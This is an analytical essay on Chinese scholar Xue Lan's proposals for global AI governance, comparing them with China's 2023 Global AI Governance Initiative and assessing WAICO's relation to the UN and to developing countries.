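Xue argues that help can also create a new kind of dependence. He accuses "individual countries" of promoting AI tied to their own technology stack (the full set of chips, cloud services, models and applications) in the name of empowerment. He says the technology giants behind these offers invest to lock in the lower layers of the stack. He does not name the United States here, but earlier in the essay he attacks a strategy of "full-stack AI export", which is American policy.

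The same test applies to China. In the July interview, Xue said that Chinese companies might go abroad to install AI systems and build infrastructure, and that this would bring them business if it followed market principles. They could also bring home ideas from the new applications. There is nothing wrong with mutual benefit, but an American cloud company could make the same argument. Xue is more direct in the October essay, where he writes that cooperation in farming, health and education would strengthen support for China's positions on governance, and that nobody should underestimate its strategic value. A government that relies on Chinese engineers to keep its systems running may find it awkward to vote against China.

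Some people in developing countries worry about depending on any outside supplier. Egypt's former prime minister Essam Sharaf warned in Cairo in September 2026 that AI could leave the Global South more reliant on outside software, data and computing power. Xinhua's *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026) mostly praised China but reported his warning, which applies to Chinese suppliers too.

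The best reply is that a country can keep control of an open model. Once a ministry has downloaded the model's weights, it can run them on its own machines, retrain them in its own language and keep using them even if it falls out with the supplier. With a closed model offered online, a foreign company can cut off access. Xue relies on this difference when he says that countries should develop their own applications on a basis they control.

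The reply works well for the model itself, though a government that wants the next version still depends on the developer to publish it. An adapted model also retains its developer's choices about what to train on and what to refuse, so fluent Amharic does not guarantee an Ethiopian point of view. The reply also does little about the infrastructure the model runs on. If one foreign company supplies the chips, builds the data centre and holds the maintenance contract, a free model will not make it easy to switch suppliers.

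In November 2026 China launched a box that runs the Mazu system locally, takes in local weather observations and can work without the cloud. This allows local control over daily operation, but the wider system draws on China's Fengyun satellites, and upgrades will presumably come from China too.

Cai and Guan recommend that cooperation agreements include clauses against lock-in. Such a clause might let a government export its data in a common format, replace the model, and receive the documents that another contractor would need to take over. Xue does not ask for anything like this. China's open models do fairly well by his test, but its infrastructure deals would need checking contract by contract.

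### Does the Global South have one voice?

Over 140 countries could co-sponsor a resolution on capacity building because it required little of them. They would find it harder to agree on strict rules for powerful models, since their interests differ. Cai and Guan sort developing countries into four groups by what they can do and what they want from AI governance. Most African Union members put development first. Southeast Asian countries try to balance outside rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want their own technology and regulation. Pacific and Caribbean states mostly work through regional and international bodies.

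These groups are rough because "most of Africa" covers governments at very different stages. Okolo and Raji count 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies by July 2025, out of 55 African Union members. Still, the conclusion seems sound. Cai and Guan expect the Global South to form loose alliances on particular issues, such as cheaper computing, open models and data in local languages, and do not expect it to become a third pole beside the United States and China soon.

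It is also unclear whether China belongs to the group. Chinese officials and scholars often speak of "China and other Global South countries", but Cai and Guan define the Global South as countries outside the core of the AI industry and its rule-making. That definition hardly fits China, which Xue thinks is one of the two countries that can build the largest models. China can support developing countries' demands, but it has a supplier's interests on questions such as who may release a powerful model or who profits from a data centre in Ethiopia.

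India has a similar problem on a smaller scale. It hosted the Delhi summit in the name of the Global South, but it also wants to be an AI power. Xue proposes that small groups settle the sensitive questions. Judging by the core group in the summit memo he co-signed, the developing countries most likely to be invited are the ones that need help least.

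## How the proposal relates to China's Global AI Governance Initiative

The Chinese government has been asking for a larger voice for developing countries since October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short, non-binding statement of principles. China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent the full text to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023). Most of the themes in Xue's proposal already appear in the initiative, so it is unclear how much of the proposal is Xue's own.

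### What the 2023 text asks for

The initiative starts from the principle that every country should have the same right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system", meaning its form of government. The text therefore opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, technological monopolies, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It does not name the United States, but Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* (2023), reads it partly as a reply to American restrictions on China's chip industry.

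Under the initiative's sovereignty principle, AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to. The initiative also opposes using AI to spread disinformation or to interfere in another country's politics and "social order". Huang notes that the initiative made sovereignty a principle in its own right. Three months earlier, China had told the UN Security Council only that rules should suit each country's conditions.

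The initiative's safety clauses are closer to Western proposals. China wanted a system for testing AI according to risk, and wanted developers to build systems that people can monitor, trace and control. The text ends by calling for developing countries to have more representation and more help. It also supports discussions within the UN on setting up "an international institution to govern AI". That goes further than anything Xue asks of the UN, although it commits China only to discussions.

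### From a statement to an organisation

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan in Shanghai and proposed WAICO in the same speech. The plan, published in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI an international public good. Its principles include sovereignty, development, safety and open cooperation, so it mostly continues the ideas of the 2023 initiative.

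Two months later, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting that China supported the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance (Ma, 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). He also hoped that WAICO and the UN Global Dialogue would reinforce each other. Xue used the same phrase, "main channel", in October 2026. The UN-centered part of the proposal was thus official policy a year before Xue's fullest statement of it.

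Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 covered open innovation, safety, respect for different cultures, and better global governance. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, Xi (2026) asked countries to recognise the UN's "important role", a milder phrase than Ma's, and to agree on a common framework soon. He also spoke of preventing a loss of control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thinks this was his first known mention of that risk for AI in particular. But she adds that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and a preference for domestic technology.

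Xi announced in the same speech that WAICO had been established. Less than three years after supporting talks about an institution inside the UN, China had founded one outside it.

### Where Xue and the initiative differ

Xue is not known to have commented on the initiative in autumn 2023. Tsinghua University's *Industry experts call for AI governance, cooperation* (2023) reports that his Tsinghua colleague Zhu Rongsheng praised it at the time for giving developing countries a stronger voice. The comparison below therefore relies on what Xue said and wrote later, mostly in 2026. The official texts were available to him by then, so where he agrees with them, he may just be repeating them.

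| Subject | The initiative | Xue |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | Equal rights for every country | Agrees, and proposes open models and large training courses |
| Sovereignty | Suppliers obey local law and do not interfere in politics | Countries build applications on technology they control |
| Exclusive groups | Opposes groups that obstruct other countries' AI | Opposes technology blockades but accepts small groups for sensitive issues |
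| Safety testing | Tests based on levels of risk | Countries accept each other's tests, starting with the gravest dangers |
| Developing countries | More representation and voice | Agrees, but plans no extra seats outside the UN |
| The UN | Talks there about a new institution | The main channel, but slow and short of resources |
| Privacy, bias and military AI | A clause or more on each | Rarely discusses them |

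Xue is more specific than the initiative about how the parts would work. The initiative favours common standards and wide participation but has nothing like his interface rules. It also sets no order of tasks, whereas Xue wants WAICO to earn trust through safety testing and training before it tries to do more.

Xue is also franker about the UN. He doubts that its procedures can keep up with AI, while neither the initiative nor the speeches by Ma and Xi mention any weakness in it. His criticism looks independent, but it also helps the official case, because if the UN cannot put its decisions into practice, the world has more need of a new organisation that can. In the October essay, Xue praises WAICO immediately after describing the UN's lack of power.

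The clauses of the initiative that Xue doesn't discuss in his October essay are mostly about protecting individuals. They call for privacy, safeguards against discrimination by ethnicity, belief or gender, and ethical review of research. In Washington in April 2026, Xue did mention China's personal information law, but only as one layer of the country's domestic regulation. Perhaps he thinks such matters belong in national law, which would leave a plan for global governance that gives countries rights but hardly mentions people.

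### Agile governance

One phrase in the initiative does seem to lead back to Xue. It asks countries to "implement agile governance", an idea Xue has promoted for years. He explained it to Senator Sanders in three parts, in the exchange that the Institute for AI International Governance published:

1. Regulators should act quickly and accept some holes in the rules, which they can repair later.
2. Governments and companies should stop playing cat and mouse and work on the risks together.
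3. Governments should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge would do, unless there is a clear danger to the public.

He gave China's own rules as an example. The country began with general principles, added laws on data and cybersecurity, and then issued temporary measures on generative AI when chatbots arrived. It did not try to write one complete AI law.

Those general principles came from the national expert committee that Xue chairs. In June 2019 it published eight of them, the eighth being agile governance. The phrase then appeared in Xi's initiative in 2023. Xue concludes the October essay by applying a similar idea globally, advising countries to turn what they already agree on into working mechanisms rather than look for a perfect plan.

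Xue may have had some influence on the initiative. A committee under him used the term "agile governance" four years before the government put it in a major diplomatic text, and officials would have known the committee's work because the government had set it up. But the World Economic Forum had already published a paper on agile governance in January 2018, so officials could have picked up the term elsewhere. The shared term also doesn't show who drafted the initiative or whether Xue changed anyone's mind.

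If the initiative took the phrase "agile governance" from Xue, it left out much of what he meant by it. The initiative mentions agile governance next to a "rapid and effective response" to different levels of risk, so it keeps the emphasis on speed. But it does not mention light punishment or connect agility with working with companies.

Agility is also harder to achieve between countries than within one. A Chinese regulator can revise a temporary measure by itself, but the initiative calls for countries to decide by consensus, so dozens of governments would have to agree to every revision of a global rule.

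### What WAICO is

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is therefore not a UN agency, and following the Charter's purposes does not make it accountable to the General Assembly.

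The original 29 founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Xue counts eight later members, and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The business newspaper Yicai reported that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November, so one more had presumably joined. These 38 countries are about a fifth of the UN's membership and do not include the United States or any EU country.

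China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to the text of its decision. The foreign ministry said that China was the first member to ratify it and described the organisation as still in preparation. The agreement covers WAICO's structure and decision procedures, but Chinese reports have not explained how members will vote or who will pay.

In July, Xinhua's Chinese service described three main tasks for WAICO. It will give priority to capacity building through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It will match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encourage them to build open-source software together. It will also support the UN and help carry out the Global Digital Compact. Xinhua also said that membership would bring no "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development.

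This list does not include safety testing, though safety is among the agreement's general aims. Xue's request that WAICO begin with safety work goes beyond the announced programme, and is probably his clearest departure from official policy. This may be hard to achieve, because a serious testing system would constrain WAICO's members, and China has told them to expect few constraints.

### Does WAICO complement the UN or compete with it?

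Xue says it is a "complete misconception" that WAICO might replace the UN in some areas. In the *People's Daily* interview that Pekingnology translated, he argued that the UN's strength is its legitimacy, because a country that ignores a UN measure faces moral condemnation. He added that many problems also need practical work, which WAICO can do. He linked this to the Global Governance Initiative, a 2025 proposal by Xi that is not limited to AI and whose last principle is to concentrate on action.

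UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (Guterres, 2026), the UN's text of his speech the next day, he thanked China for bringing the participants together. Xue's argument works well for training, because an engineer from Togo can take a course in Shanghai without interfering with the work of Togo's diplomats at the Dialogue in Geneva, or the reverse.

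The case for rivalry comes partly from researchers at Xue's own university, though not from his institute. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its planned design with 14 other AI bodies and agreements a month before the founding. They rated how strongly each one emphasised certain themes, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 per theme, and combined five of the ratings:

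orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A high score means a body puts sovereignty and development first, and a low score means it puts rights and safety first. WAICO scored +2, the 2023 initiative +1.5, the UN's panel and Dialogue 0, and the EU's AI law −2. WAICO was also to be open to any state, whatever its values. Among the 15 cases, only China's own initiative combined similarly open membership with a similarly high score. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would anchor a second pole in AI governance. They see it as an example of "competitive regime creation", in which states that dislike the existing institutions build new ones to challenge their rules.

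The ratings come from founding statements, so they measure what WAICO's sponsors promised, not how WAICO behaves. The formula also treats safety and development as opposites, although a body could work hard on both. If WAICO took up Xue's safety agenda, its score would move towards the UN's.

Relations with other institutions might get worse, though, if WAICO's members agree to accept one another's safety tests. China would be inside this arrangement and the United States outside it, while the reverse is true of the existing International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A developer could then pass in one group and fail in the other, which is the kind of split Xue complains about. His proposal could avoid this by letting non-members join the testing scheme or by having the UN link the two groups, but he has not proposed either.

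WAICO will probably complement the UN as long as it trains people and runs projects, but it is more likely to compete with the UN if it starts to set rules. Some of its supporters want it to have a larger role. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said at the Shanghai conference that it could become a leading institution shaping the future of global AI.

### Self-interest, illiberal values and the case for engagement

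The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026), a commentary from an Australian security think tank, calls Beijing's effort largely self-serving. It quotes the law professor Henry Gao, who says China wants access to foreign models, chips, talent and research because it needs them at this stage. It also considers Xi brazen for complaining that countries stretch the idea of national security, since China does the same with data and rare earths. More seriously, it accuses China of wanting to export rules that ignore human and political rights.

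The first charge, self-interest, is easy to accept, but it is a problem mainly when it changes the terms of the help. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that she sees WAICO as a way to push developing countries towards Chinese technology. She also thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found such bodies, but wants to see a broader range of members before she believes it is working.

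The initiative's text gives some support to the charge about values. It does not contain the phrase "human rights", and a government could use its clause against disturbing the "social order" to defend censorship. It also endorses privacy, democracy, freedom and non-discrimination, but these endorsements do not prove much. As Huang points out, China signed a UNESCO declaration in 2021 that called for an end to mass surveillance, which would have banned some of China's own practices. WAICO has barely begun to operate, so it is too early to say whether it will spread illiberal rules.

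Huang nevertheless made a good case in 2023 that democracies can work with China on dangers both sides recognise, as they do on climate change and nuclear weapons, without being naive about its motives. Democracies should also open their own forums to developing countries, which will otherwise be heard only where China has too much influence. The case for working with China on shared dangers has since grown stronger. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant concern when Chinese companies lagged, and take it more seriously now that those companies are near the frontier.

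### How far this applies to Xue

Xue is open about the national interest in his proposal. In the October essay, he describes a "reverse supply" strategy in which China provides safety governance while others are cutting back and offers public goods when poorer countries need them most. He calls this timing the key to the wide recognition he says China's programme has won. The Strategist article would probably accept this description of the strategy but object to its purpose.

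The charge of spreading illiberal values applies less well to Xue. He does not argue for censorship or surveillance, and he wants scientists to keep working together even when their governments disagree. But critics can fairly fault him for not discussing individual rights.

Xue praises China's leadership more at home than in Washington. In the *People's Daily* interview he admired Xi's "vision and foresight" and said that no other country guides AI as actively as China. The October essay criticises the United States, the EU, the UN and India's plan for a separate safety network, but does not criticise China. In Washington he conceded that Chinese regulation "still has weaknesses and problems", and he rejected the idea that the United States and China are in a race.

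Xue is fairly consistent about the danger. The Washington panel was about existential risk, but his most explicit warning came in *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, alongside the praise. He said that humanity must keep ultimate control of AI and prevent a stage in which AI improves itself without human engineers, because nobody could know how capable it would become. He also mentioned that more and more people who work in AI wonder whether to pause its development.

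Xue differs with the government mostly on how to carry out its programme, and he has not publicly opposed any part of it. Mutual recognition of safety evaluations is the idea most likely to require a concession from China, because Chinese regulators would have to accept foreign testers' findings about Chinese models, including findings that a model is too dangerous to release. Xue has not said whether regulators would do so.
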